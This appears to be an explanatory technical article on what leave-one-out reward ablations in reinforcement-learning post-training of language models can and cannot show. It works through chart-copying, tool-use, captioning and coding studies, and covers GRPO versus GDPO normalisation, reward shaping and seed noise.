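# What leave-one-out reward ablations can and cannot show about learned behavioural structure

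## What is a leave-one-out reward ablation, and what do people conclude from it?

A leave-one-out reward ablation is an experiment that tests what each part of the reward contributes to a model trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces outputs, each output earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to raise that reward. The reward is often a sum of several terms, one for each behaviour the developers want. Researchers train the model once with all the terms, then once more per term with that term left out, and compare the resulting models on a set of metrics. If leaving out a term for polite wording lowers the politeness score and hardly changes the other scores, researchers credit the politeness to that term. Many people go further and conclude that the model has learned politeness as something separate from its accuracy or brevity.

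### Policies, rewards and weighted sums

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible response some probability. The reward is a score for a response, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. The score can come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this step as part of post-training, the set of methods that make a language model useful after its initial training on large amounts of text.

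One grade seldom covers everything a developer cares about. A response should be correct, but perhaps also short, safe and in a fixed format. So developers write several reward terms and add them up, usually with weights:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here K is the number of terms, r₁ is the score from the first term, and w₁ is the weight on that score. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two reward terms to train a model to call external tools. The first term is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. The second runs from −3 to 3 and measures how closely the tool calls match the correct ones.

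According to Liu and colleagues, the common practice is to sum the reward terms and apply Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to the total. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's total reward with the group average. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, by an amount that depends on how widely the group's rewards are spread. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, uses a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline instead of the group average.

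### One model per missing term

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an ablation as a controlled experiment that isolates one component while everything else stays fixed. For a reward with K terms, this means training K+1 models, with one full run that uses every term and K ablated runs that each leave out one. The results go into a table with a row for each model and a column for each metric. If each term has its own metric, the table contains a square block whose diagonal shows each term's metric in the run that left out that term. A fall on the diagonal is called a targeted drop, and a change anywhere else in the block is called an off-target change.

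The design is appealing partly because it needs few training runs. With four terms it needs five, whereas trying every combination of one or more terms would need fifteen.

Researchers differ on what "leaving out" a term involves. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of models that act in physical or simulated environments, removes one of three reward terms and leaves the weights on the other two unchanged. Other researchers raise the remaining weights to keep the total the same. They also differ on how much of the training to repeat. *SurgQ-VLM* (2026), which deals with questions about surgical video, starts from a checkpoint that has already had supervised training (training on example answers) and reruns only the reinforcement learning. These choices produce different experiments, but their results tables look much the same.

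### A worked case: copying charts

In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) to copy scientific charts. The model receives a picture of a chart and writes Python code to redraw it. It then compares its drawing with the original, lists the errors, and revises the code, for up to three rounds. The fidelity reward for a drawing is a weighted sum of four scores, all computed by one automatic pipeline. The semantic score covers text such as titles and axis labels; the layout score covers the positions of panels and their elements; the style score covers fonts, gridlines and stroke texture; and the colour score compares the colours of matching bars, lines and other marks. Each score has a weight of 0.25 in the full run.

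Training had two stages. In the warm-up the model generated many sequences of drafts and revisions, a search procedure used the reward to select the good ones, and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning came second, with a multi-step version of PPO rather than GRPO. For the ablation Duan and colleagues took the smaller of their two models, with 4 billion parameters. They set one weight to zero, raised the other three to 0.33, and reran both stages, once for each of the four terms. They tested the models on ChartMimic, a public benchmark of charts to reproduce. After reinforcement learning the results were these:

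| Training run | Code that runs (%) | Overall visual score | Semantic | Layout | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 98.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Without semantic term | 97.2 | 51.5 | **38.2** | 80.5 | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| Without layout term | 98.1 | 53.4 | 83.9 | **42.4** | 66.8 | 68.3 |
| Without style term | 97.6 | 68.2 | 84.7 | 78.4 | **44.5** | 73.8 |
| Without colour term | 97.9 | 66.4 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 72.2 | **40.5** |

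Without the semantic term, the semantic score falls from 84.5 to 38.2, while layout rises from 78.8 to 80.5 and style and colour each gain about half a point. Removing the layout, style or colour term lowers the matching score by 36.4, 28.1 or 33.8 points, respectively. Across the four ablations, nine of the twelve changes in the other scores are smaller than one point. At least 97% of the generated code still runs for every model, so the ablated models have not simply broken down.

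Removing the layout term also lowered style by 5.8 points and colour by 6.0. These drops are small next to the 36.4-point drop in layout itself, but several times larger than nearly all the other off-diagonal changes.

Duan and colleagues call the pattern "Decoupled Sensitivity". They say that disabling one term makes its own score collapse, while the other scores stay stable or rise slightly because the model has fewer constraints to satisfy. This fits three of the four rows, but their discussion does not mention that the style and colour scores fall in the layout row. The overall visual score falls in every ablated run, to between 51.5 and 68.2. From this they also conclude that the model needs all four terms together, or it ends up with degenerate solutions such as correct geometry with the wrong labels.

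The same study also gives scores for the models after the warm-up alone, and most of the pattern was already there. At that point the semantic score was 75.4 with all four terms and 32.2 without the semantic term, a gap of 43.2 points. Reinforcement learning widened it only to 46.3. For style, the gap grew from 27.4 to 28.1. So the ablation measures a term's effect across the whole recipe, and in this recipe much of the difference came from the choice of examples to imitate. A reader who saw only the table above could easily credit the whole difference to reinforcement learning.

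### Other tables, other readings

Few tables are as clean as this one. *ProRL* (2026), a study of recommender systems, removes three reward terms in turn on three datasets. Each term has a matching metric, and these are click-through rate and two measures abbreviated IoI and IoR. The text reports that removing a term mainly lowers its matching metric, and that in certain cases all the metrics fall. On the Amazon-Book dataset, removing the IoR term lowered IoR from 1,383 to 126, but it also lowered IoI from 2.98 to 1.15 and click-through rate from 0.857 to 0.759. On MovieLens-1M, the matching fails for two of the three terms, because removing the click-through term lowered IoI and IoR more than removing their own terms did.

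*ProRL* interprets the broad losses as a sign that the terms are "mutually reinforcing", whereas in the chart study narrow drops were taken as evidence that the terms are decoupled. If both readings are accepted, either pattern supports the design, and almost the only result that would count against a term is an improvement after its removal.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, have such a result. They trained models to complete tasks through sequences of calls to software tools, using GRPO and five reward terms:

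- validity, for calls that are well formed and execute without error (weight 0.5)
- coverage, for completing the required steps in the right order (0.5)
- efficiency, a penalty for calls beyond a budget (0.15)
- tool names, for choosing the right tools (0.2)
- argument values, for filling in the right details (0.1).

They dropped each term in turn on a model with 4 billion parameters and scored the results on three outside benchmarks. BFCL Multi-Turn tests multi-step function calling. τ²-bench tests conversations with a simulated customer in airline, retail and telecom settings. T-Eval scores six tool-use skills, planning among them. None of the three is the special metric of any one term, so this table has no diagonal. It gives changes from the full run, in points:

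| Change to the reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validity term | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| No coverage term | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| No efficiency term | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| No tool-name term | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| No argument-value term | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Efficiency term kept, no slack in the budget | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

Most removals lower scores on at least two benchmarks, and some raise one score while lowering another. Without the argument-value term, the model did better on BFCL and clearly worse on τ²-bench. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that the model went back to making calls aggressively once nothing rewarded careful arguments. Elsewhere they write that this term consistently improves all three benchmarks, which does not fit the BFCL result. In the last row, keeping the efficiency penalty but allowing no spare calls lowered the BFCL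 score more than deleting the penalty did, so a badly set term can do more harm than a missing one. Overall, they conclude only that every term matters on at least one benchmark.

A paper can draw a bolder conclusion from far fewer measurements. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained models to ask a clarifying question when a picture does not hold enough information, for example when someone asks whether driving in the left lane is allowed and the answer depends on the country. They used five reward terms and removed three of them, each in a separate run. They scored every model on one outcome, the effectiveness of its clarifying questions. The full run scored 0.248. The score fell to 0.145 without the term for resolving the ambiguity, 0.107 without the term for novelty, and 0.126 without the term for relevance. They concluded that each component "addresses a distinct failure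 mode".

The scores support the view that each removal hurt, but they cannot show that the failures were distinct. There is only one column of scores, and three different failures would lower it in the same way as one failure with three causes. Cao and colleagues describe generic or redundant questions without the novelty term, and questions that drift off the subject without the relevance term, but they would have needed measures of redundancy and drift to test those descriptions. When they removed all three terms at once, the score fell to 0.101, barely below the score with only the novelty term removed. Three separate problems whose damage added up would probably have lowered the score further. However, a good question may need all three qualities at once, in which case losing any one would ruin it.

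*SurgQ-VLM* has a similar limitation. Removing any single component lowered its score on the main accuracy measure by about 1.9 points, and near-equal losses on one measure don't show what each component does.

### Three claims

Researchers use the same kind of table to support three different claims, and it helps to write down what each one needs. Let M_j(full) be the full run's score on metric j, and let M_j(−i) be the score of the model trained without term i. The difference is

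D_ij = M_j(full) − M_j(−i).

The effect claim is that including a reward term changed a metric under this training recipe. For the semantic term in the chart study, D is 46.3 points on the semantic score. The claim requires two training recipes, one metric, and some reason to think the difference is bigger than chance would produce between two runs of the same recipe. Most of the tool-use study's claims are effect claims.

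The selectivity claim adds that the term had almost no effect on the other behaviours. In the notation, D_ii is large and D_ij is close to zero whenever j differs from i. Testing this claim requires a separate metric for each term, so a single outcome measure cannot support it, however large the drops are. It also requires a decision about how close to zero is close enough. Taken at face value, the chart study supports selectivity well for the semantic, style and colour terms, and less well for layout.

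The structure claim is that the trained model holds the behaviours as separate dispositions or mechanisms. This goes beyond selectivity, and a larger or cleaner table would not establish it. Every D compares two models from two training recipes, whereas the structure claim is about the internals of one model, the full run, which the experiment never inspected or altered. For charts, the claim would be that one part of the finished model handles label text and another handles placement, so an engineer could disturb the first and leave the second intact. If that were true, we would also expect the same independence on charts quite unlike those in the benchmark.

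Duan and colleagues do not claim this. They use "decoupled" to describe how scores respond to rewards, but a reader can easily infer "the model has decoupled skills" from "the scores are decoupled" without noticing.

The structure claim would be useful if true, because designers could treat each reward weight as a separate control. They could strengthen one behaviour without retesting all the others, and trace a fault in a new model to a particular reward term. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning in post-training, sets out a diagnostic map of this kind, but calls it a "design hypothesis" because the runs that removed single components were only partly finished.

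Whether a model's behaviours are separable matters more to people who audit its dispositions. Liu and colleagues list safety and gender bias, along with efficiency and coherence, among the preferences that a single model now has to meet. If a model's caution about dangerous requests were separate from its tendency to be brief, an auditor could test the caution alone and expect the result to hold after a change to the brevity reward. If the two were entangled, any retraining for brevity would require a new safety test. Benchmark scores cover only the prompts in the benchmark, but an auditor usually needs to know how the model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried.

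A table with large drops on the diagonal and little change elsewhere is some evidence for separate mechanisms, because a model with separate mechanisms would probably produce one. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a model without separate mechanisms would produce the same table, and the ablation does not estimate that.

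## What exactly does removing one reward term measure?

A leave-one-out ablation estimates how much a metric would change, on average, if developers trained the same starting model without one of the reward terms. This is a causal question, and because researchers choose which runs get which reward, they needn't worry that the runs differed to begin with. However, it is hard to change only the reward term, because removing it usually alters other parts of the training too.

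### The quantity behind the table

Statisticians define causal effects through potential outcomes, which are the results that one case would show under each treatment it might receive. Here the case is a training recipe run with a particular seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), and the treatment is the set of reward terms, S. Let M_j(S) be the score on metric j after training on S. For a removed term i, the ablation estimates

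τ_ij = E[M_j(all)] − E[M_j(all without i)],

where E means the average over training seeds. The difference D_ij between one full run and one ablated run is a noisy estimate of τ_ij. Giving both runs the same seed helps only briefly, because after the first update the two models differ, sample different answers and learn from them.

Removing one reward term measures its total effect on a metric, both direct and indirect. For example, if a brevity term shortens answers, and shorter answers contain fewer false statements, removing the term will lower accuracy. That whole drop counts as an effect of the brevity term, even though the term doesn't reward accuracy directly. A developer can use this total effect to decide whether to keep the term, but it doesn't isolate what the term taught the model directly.

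The effect of removing a term also depends on which other reward terms were present and on their weights. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. Under GRPO, the share of over-long answers on AIME, a competition test, changed by less than half a percentage point. It rose clearly only when the length weight reached 0.25. An ablation compares the full weight with zero, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a partial cut.

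The starting model matters because it determines how much is left to learn. In the same study's tool-calling experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the required format 4.74% of the time before GRPO training and 76.33% after it. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 58.37% to 81.64%. A format term could therefore have contributed to a gain of about 72 percentage points in the smaller model and 23 in the larger.

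The number of training steps can also change an ablation's result. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped and later recovered. If they had removed the length term and stopped at step 100, they would probably have concluded that the term harms correctness. If they had stopped later, they might have found much less harm.

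### Removal changes several things at once

Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, sets out when an experiment on X supports a simple conclusion about X's effect on Y. The intervention should act directly on X, have no direct link to Y, and fully determine X. An intervention that also affects Y by another route is called "fat-hand". Scheines regards a direct effect on Y as fatal, but if the intervention acts on a third variable Z that influences Y, a researcher can still correct for this by comparing cases with the same Z. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely, and *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) applies it to any intervention with more than one target.

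Most reward ablations are fat-handed, meaning they change more than the term they remove, but the separate effects can still be recovered. In the chart-copying study, Duan and colleagues' semantic ablation removed the reward for correct text and raised the remaining weights, strengthening the rewards for layout, style and colour by about a third. That extra weight would explain the small rise in the layout score just as well as the lighter constraints to which they attribute it.

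Leaving the other weights at 0.25 would also have changed more than the removed term. The total reward could then reach only 0.75, but the warm-up stage searches for sequences of drafts that end with a reward of 1.0, a perfect match. Changing the scale of the reward likewise changes the effect of any fixed threshold or penalty.

The chart study also changed the starting point of reinforcement learning, because each ablated run repeated the warm-up without the missing term. Let M(W, R) be the score when the warm-up uses the terms W and reinforcement learning uses the terms R. Duan and colleagues measured M(all, all) and M(without i, without i). To find what term i does during reinforcement learning, they would also have needed M(all, without i), which starts from the ordinary warm-up. The 3.1 points by which the semantic gap grew after the warm-up can't replace that measurement, because the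 two models entered reinforcement learning in very different states and the growth mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the different starting points.

A term can also take a gate with it, meaning a rule that decides when some reward counts. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to describe images, using three terms:

- precision, the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something one could point to in the image
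- recall, the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers
- linguistic quality, a judge model's score for clarity, fluency and coherence.

The linguistic reward counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference, so setting its weight to zero also removes the limit on length. Without the reward, the average caption length rose from 203 to 375, and the score on CapArena, a benchmark that compares captions head to head, fell from −12.0 to −51.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality needs its own reward.

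Another of their experiments suggests that length caused much of the decline. They kept the linguistic term but loosened the upper limit to three times the reference length. Caption length grew to 313, CapArena fell to −62.7, and scores on their two other benchmarks were within a point of those from the run without the linguistic term. The overall results were nearly the same even though this run still rewarded fluency. However, simple subtraction can't separate the effects of length and the linguistic term. When Ye and colleagues removed the length rule entirely and kept the linguistic term, caption length fell to 81.

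An incentive can also survive the removal of its reward term if another term is gated on the same behaviour. In their coding experiments, Liu and colleagues give the length reward only when the program passes every test. If the term for passing tests were removed, the model would still need to pass them to get the length reward, so the ablation would understate how much the incentive to pass tests matters.

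"Without term i" can therefore refer to several different experiments. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this problem with a hypothetical case. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one that promotes heart disease and one that prevents it. A treatment can bring the total to a medium level with either kind high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if the harmful kind is high and 0.1 if the protective kind is high. Researchers running a randomised trial would find whichever figure their treatment produced, and could not tell from the trial that reaching the same total another way gives a very different result. In the terms of *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019), setting total cholesterol is a compound treatment, which violates the assumption that a treatment has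 only one version.

Running more seeds will not fix this, since every repeat uses the same version of the reward term. Researchers can say exactly what they changed, or test two versions and see whether the result holds. The captioning study includes a second version of its recall term, with older and weaker reference captions. On DCScore, a benchmark for correct and complete captions, the full run scored 52.0 with the newer references and 46.8 with the older ones. Without any recall term, the score was 51.8. Including the term therefore raised the score by 0.2 points with the newer captions and lowered it by 5.0 with the older ones. The captions also set the length limit, so even this comparison changes two things.

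### A worked case in GRPO

Deleting one reward term in GRPO also rescales the others, even when researchers leave the remaining weights and gates unchanged. GRPO favours or discourages an answer according to its advantage, which is the answer's total reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's totals (a measure of their spread). The rescaling occurs because that standard deviation depends on every term.

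Four answers to one prompt might score (1, 1, 0, 0) on correctness and (1, 0, 1, 0) on format, for totals of (2, 1, 1, 0). The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). Without the format term, the totals are (1, 1, 0, 0), the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are (1, 1, −1, −1).

The second answer is correct but badly formatted. With both terms, training ignores it, and with correctness alone, training favours it as much as the first. To see the overall pressure on correctness, compare the average advantage of the two correct answers with that of the two wrong ones. The gap is 1.41 with both terms and 2 without format. Removing the format term has made the push towards correctness 41% stronger, although nobody touched the correctness reward or its weight. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for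 the standard deviation, which shrinks all these advantages but leaves the 41% unchanged.)

The size of the side effect depends on how the two scores line up within a group. If format scores matched correctness exactly, the totals would be (2, 2, 0, 0) and the advantages (1, 1, −1, −1), the same as for correctness alone, so deleting format would change nothing for this prompt. If format scores were the exact opposite, every total would be 1 and every advantage zero, and the group would provide no training signal until the format term was deleted. A single deletion therefore changes the effective weight on correctness by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt and shifts as the model learns.

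The usual precaution of raising the remaining weights makes no difference under GRPO. Multiplying all the remaining terms by the same number scales the average and the spread of the rewards equally, so the number cancels when GRPO divides by the spread. The precaution does matter for methods that use the raw size of the reward, including the one in the chart study.

### Does GDPO make ablations cleaner?

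Liu and colleagues designed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) because GRPO gives the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. With two answers, for example, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer satisfies one reward in the first case and two in the second. GDPO first normalises each reward term separately within the group, subtracting the term's average and dividing by its spread. It then applies any weights, adds up the results, and normalises the sums across the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of terms.

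In the four-answer example, the separate step gives (1, 1, −1, −1) for correctness and (1, −1, 1, −1) for format. The correctness part is the same with or without the format term, as an ablation requires. The batch step then partly undoes this separation. If every group in the batch looked like this one, the sums (2, 0, 0, −2) would have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the final advantages would be the same as GRPO's.

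| Method | Both terms | Correctness only | Correctness gap, both terms | Correctness gap, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| GDPO before the batch step | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| GDPO after the batch step, all groups alike | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

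Removing a reward term is still easier to interpret under GDPO than under GRPO, because GDPO's last step rescales all the prompts in a batch by one common factor, while GRPO's factor varies by prompt. Under GDPO, deleting a term therefore works like a change in the size of the training steps, which a researcher can measure and correct. With K uncorrelated terms of equal weight, removing one strengthens the rest by a factor of √(K/(K−1)), which is 1.41 for two terms and 1.15 for four.

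The arithmetic is simplest in the last row of the table. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this variant, Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but leaves out the division. Removing a term therefore doesn't change the pressure from the others, at least until the models diverge. However, when Liu and colleagues dropped the division in their tool-calling task, the model never learned the format and scored 0%, and a researcher is unlikely to choose a worse training method just to get a cleaner ablation.

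GDPO trained better models in the same task. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.81%, compared with 30.18% for GRPO, and format compliance was 80.66%, compared with 76.33%. When Ye and colleagues replaced GDPO-style normalisation with plain GRPO in the captioning study, keeping all three reward terms, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 38.0.

Better models don't necessarily give cleaner ablations, but Liu and colleagues also published results that let us check this directly. They used both methods to train a coding model with and without a "bug" term, which rewards programs that run without errors. The table shows the effect of removing this term, in percentage points.

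| Benchmark | Programs with errors: GRPO | GDPO | Tests passed: GRPO | GDPO | Over-long answers: GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | +4.7 | +4.7 | −0.9 | +0.5 | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| CodeContests | +10.2 | +10.7 | −2.4 | +0.2 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| Codeforces | +4.5 | +3.8 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +4.8 |
| Taco | +7.7 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +3.3 | −2.9 | +0.2 |

The targeted effect is almost identical under the two methods, averaging just under 7 points. Off-target changes in length are smaller under GDPO, averaging 2.5 points in absolute size against 3.8 under GRPO, while changes in tests passed average about 1.4 points under both. However, removing the bug term lowered the pass rate on three of four benchmarks under GRPO and raised it on all four under GDPO. These changes are small, and chance may account for some of them, but they suggest that an off-target change may not be a property of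 the reward term alone.

### Terms that only change the speed of learning

A reward term can produce a large drop when removed even though it has no influence on which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a class of rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Suppose an agent in a maze earns 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Wandering at random, it may take a very long time to find the exit even once. A designer can help by choosing a potential function Φ(s), which gives each position s a value that is higher nearer the exit, and adding this bonus for a move from s to s′:

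F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted bonuses along a path, each intermediate position's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting position. Every route from s₀ gets this amount, so the bonus cannot change which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

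If we remove the bonus and train for a fixed number of steps, the ablated agent may never find the exit, and the table will show a large drop. With a hundred times more training, both agents could reach the exit by the same route, and the drop would vanish. Both results are correct, because τ_ij depends on the training length. But someone who saw only the short run might conclude that the bonus defines the behaviour, when it only guided the search.

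Most reward terms for language models are not pure shaping terms. A politeness score, for example, changes which answer is best. In a task with a single answer per prompt, a pure shaping term could depend only on the prompt, so it would add the same amount to every answer in a group and GRPO would subtract it away. Shaping matters more for agents that take many steps, where developers often reward progress. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged is easy to break there. For example, if the potential is above zero at the end, the total bonus depends on where the agent stops. Plotting the metric for both runs over time helps show whether the term affected learning speed. If the gap is closing when training stops, at least part of it reflects speed.

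### Never learned, or lost?

A drop relative to the full run can come about in two ways. The ablated model may have failed to learn the behaviour, or it may have had the behaviour before training and lost it. Adding the untrained model's score, U_j, separates them:

M_j(full) − M_j(−i) = [M_j(full) − U_j] + [U_j − M_j(−i)]

The first bracket is how much the full run gained over the starting point. The second is how far the ablated run fell below the starting point, so a negative value means the ablated run still improved. Ye and colleagues include the untrained model in their ablation table, so both brackets are easy to calculate. Their third benchmark, CaptionQA, tests how well a reader can answer questions about an image from its caption alone.

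| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Full run | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 |
| Without linguistic quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 |
| All three terms, plain GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |

Removing the precision term lowered the DCScore result by 10.8 points, of which 8.7 were improvement the model didn't make and 2.1 were a loss from its starting level. Removing the linguistic term lowered the CapArena result by 39 points, of which 22 were improvement the model didn't make and 17 were a loss from its starting level. The 17-point loss shows that training with only the other two terms, and without the length limit, made captions worse in head-to-head comparisons than they had been before training. The last row is below the untrained model on every benchmark,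 although no term is missing.

Including the untrained model changes the interpretation of the chart study. Duan and colleagues report that full training raised the overall visual score by 12.5 points to 78.8, so the untrained model scored 66.3. Models trained without the style or colour term finished close to that, at 68.2 and 66.4, while those trained without the semantic or layout term finished well below it, at 51.5 and 53.4. The damage came from the warm-up, which lowered the score of the model without the semantic term to 44.8 before reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. Imitating drafts chosen without regard for their text seems to have taught the model to neglect text it could previously handle. Comparing semantic scores before and after training would test this directly, but the study gives only an overall score for the untrained model.

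Sometimes the full run also ends below the starting point. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on AIME before GRPO training and 50.2% after training with both correctness and length rewards. If removing the correctness term lowered the score further, that would show that the term had limited the decline in accuracy, but not that it had taught the model to solve AIME problems.

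### What a sound ablation establishes

Researchers can measure how much adding a reward term to a particular recipe changes the metric on average if they run several seeds with and without the term, state exactly how they removed it, and either hold everything else fixed or report what changed. Comparing both versions with the untrained model also shows whether the term built up the behaviour or protected behaviour that was already there. These are causal findings, and they support the effect claim without any theory of how the model works inside.

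Removing one reward term also gives developers the finding they usually need. In the captioning study, removing the recall term lowered DCScore by 0.2 points, CaptionQA by 0.1 and CapArena by 7.3. The CapArena drop may be noise, because Ye and colleagues report scores of both −12.0 and −19.0 for what appears to be the same full recipe. If more seeds confirmed that the loss is small, a developer who kept the precision and linguistic terms could drop the recall term and avoid having a judge model compare every caption with a reference.

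## Could the drop be training noise?

A drop in an ablation table can come from chance, because two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds get different scores. Averaging over many seeds reduces this variation, but that isn't possible when an ablation has only one run per row.

The problem is older than the use of reinforcement learning on language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues trained standard algorithms on simulated control tasks in 2018, changing only the seed. A single algorithm's results varied so much that comparisons between algorithms became unreliable. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, explains how to choose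 the number of runs, and their follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares the available statistical tests.

### Questions and seeds

A benchmark score differs from the recipe's long-run average for two reasons:

observed score = recipe's average + seed error + question error

Question error arises because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Its standard error (its typical size) is √(p(1−p)/N) for a model with true accuracy p tested on N questions, or about 2.2 points for 500 questions at 50% accuracy. Seed error arises because this run turned out better or worse than the recipe usually does. Adding questions reduces the question error but not the seed error, which only more training runs can reduce.

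Error bars often cover only the variation across test questions or episodes, not the variation between training runs. Chandra and Ng (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, trained simulated drones with ten reward terms and removed each term in turn. The error bars for each condition come from 500 test episodes of a single trained policy. In the scenario with a spreading fire, removing the reward for exploring new areas raised the area covered from about 90 grid cells to 150, the opposite of what one would expect. This could be a real side effect of the term or the result of one odd training run, and more test episodes would not show which.

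The same limit applies to p-values. To compare two models on the same questions, researchers often use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the models got right. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the two models were equally accurate in general. A tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that these two models differ. However, two models trained on the same recipe with different seeds usually differ too, and with enough questions the test will detect that difference. Even a tiny p-value therefore can't separate the effect of the reward term from the effect of the seed.

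### Why2Speak: one recipe, two opposite results

Mendi and Bent (2026) faced this problem in *Why2Speak* when they compared two rewards. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to follow a group conversation, reason in writing, and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a 30% bonus to a correct decision if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed that decision. This faithfulness bonus was meant to make decisions depend on the written reasoning. The accuracy-only run is in effect an ablation, because it leaves the bonus out.

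To measure the result, they replaced the model's reasoning with neutral filler text and counted how many decisions changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when the model kept the first half of its own reasoning. A positive "dependence gap" means that the content of the reasoning helped to hold the decision in place. The untrained model had a gap of 0.126. They trained three seeds with each reward:

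| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Accuracy with faithfulness bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

With only the first seed for each reward, the bonus would seem to have raised the gap by about three quarters. With other pairs of seeds, the apparent effect of the bonus ranges from −0.047 to +0.180. Under the accuracy-only reward, the gap changes sign between seeds. McNemar's test gives p = 0.0015 for the negative gap and p = 0.00000025 for the largest positive one, so a researcher with only one of these two runs would have reported a significant result whose direction depended on the seed.

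The difference between the two means is 0.056. Its standard error, with three runs per reward, is

√(0.091²/3 + 0.024²/3) ≈ 0.054,

so the estimated effect of the bonus is about one standard error from zero. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about −0.15 to 0.27. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards should treat the training run as the unit, and that the bonus brought no measurable improvement. Their six runs can't rule out a large effect in either direction, though.

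### Seven channels that all seemed essential

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, carried out one leave-one-out ablation in which every term seemed essential, and then another in which none did. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO. Most of the reward was for a correct final answer, with a smaller part for format. They added a score for each reasoning step, made up of seven channels:

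- logical validity
- support from retrieved documents
- confidence that matches the evidence
- new information
- agreement among several sources
- sensitivity to changes in meaning
- avoidance of unsupported padding.

The step's score was a weighted sum of the channels, unless logic or document support scored below 0.5, in which case it was the lower of those two scores.

The first ablation used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Each ablated run set one channel's weight to zero, raised the other weights to compensate, and used a single seed. The full run solved 55.6% of 500 test problems. The ablated runs solved between 44.6% and 47.4%, which is 8 to 11 points lower, whichever channel was missing.

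A comparison with plain GRPO weakens this table's evidence that every channel matters. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with plain GRPO, using none of the seven channels, and the ablated runs scored 8 to 11 points below that model too, with all p-values below 0.000004. Removing all the channels together therefore barely lowered the score, while removing any single one seemed to lower it a great deal. If the drops reflected channel importance, any six channels would have to damage the model and the seventh, whichever it was, would have to repair the damage.

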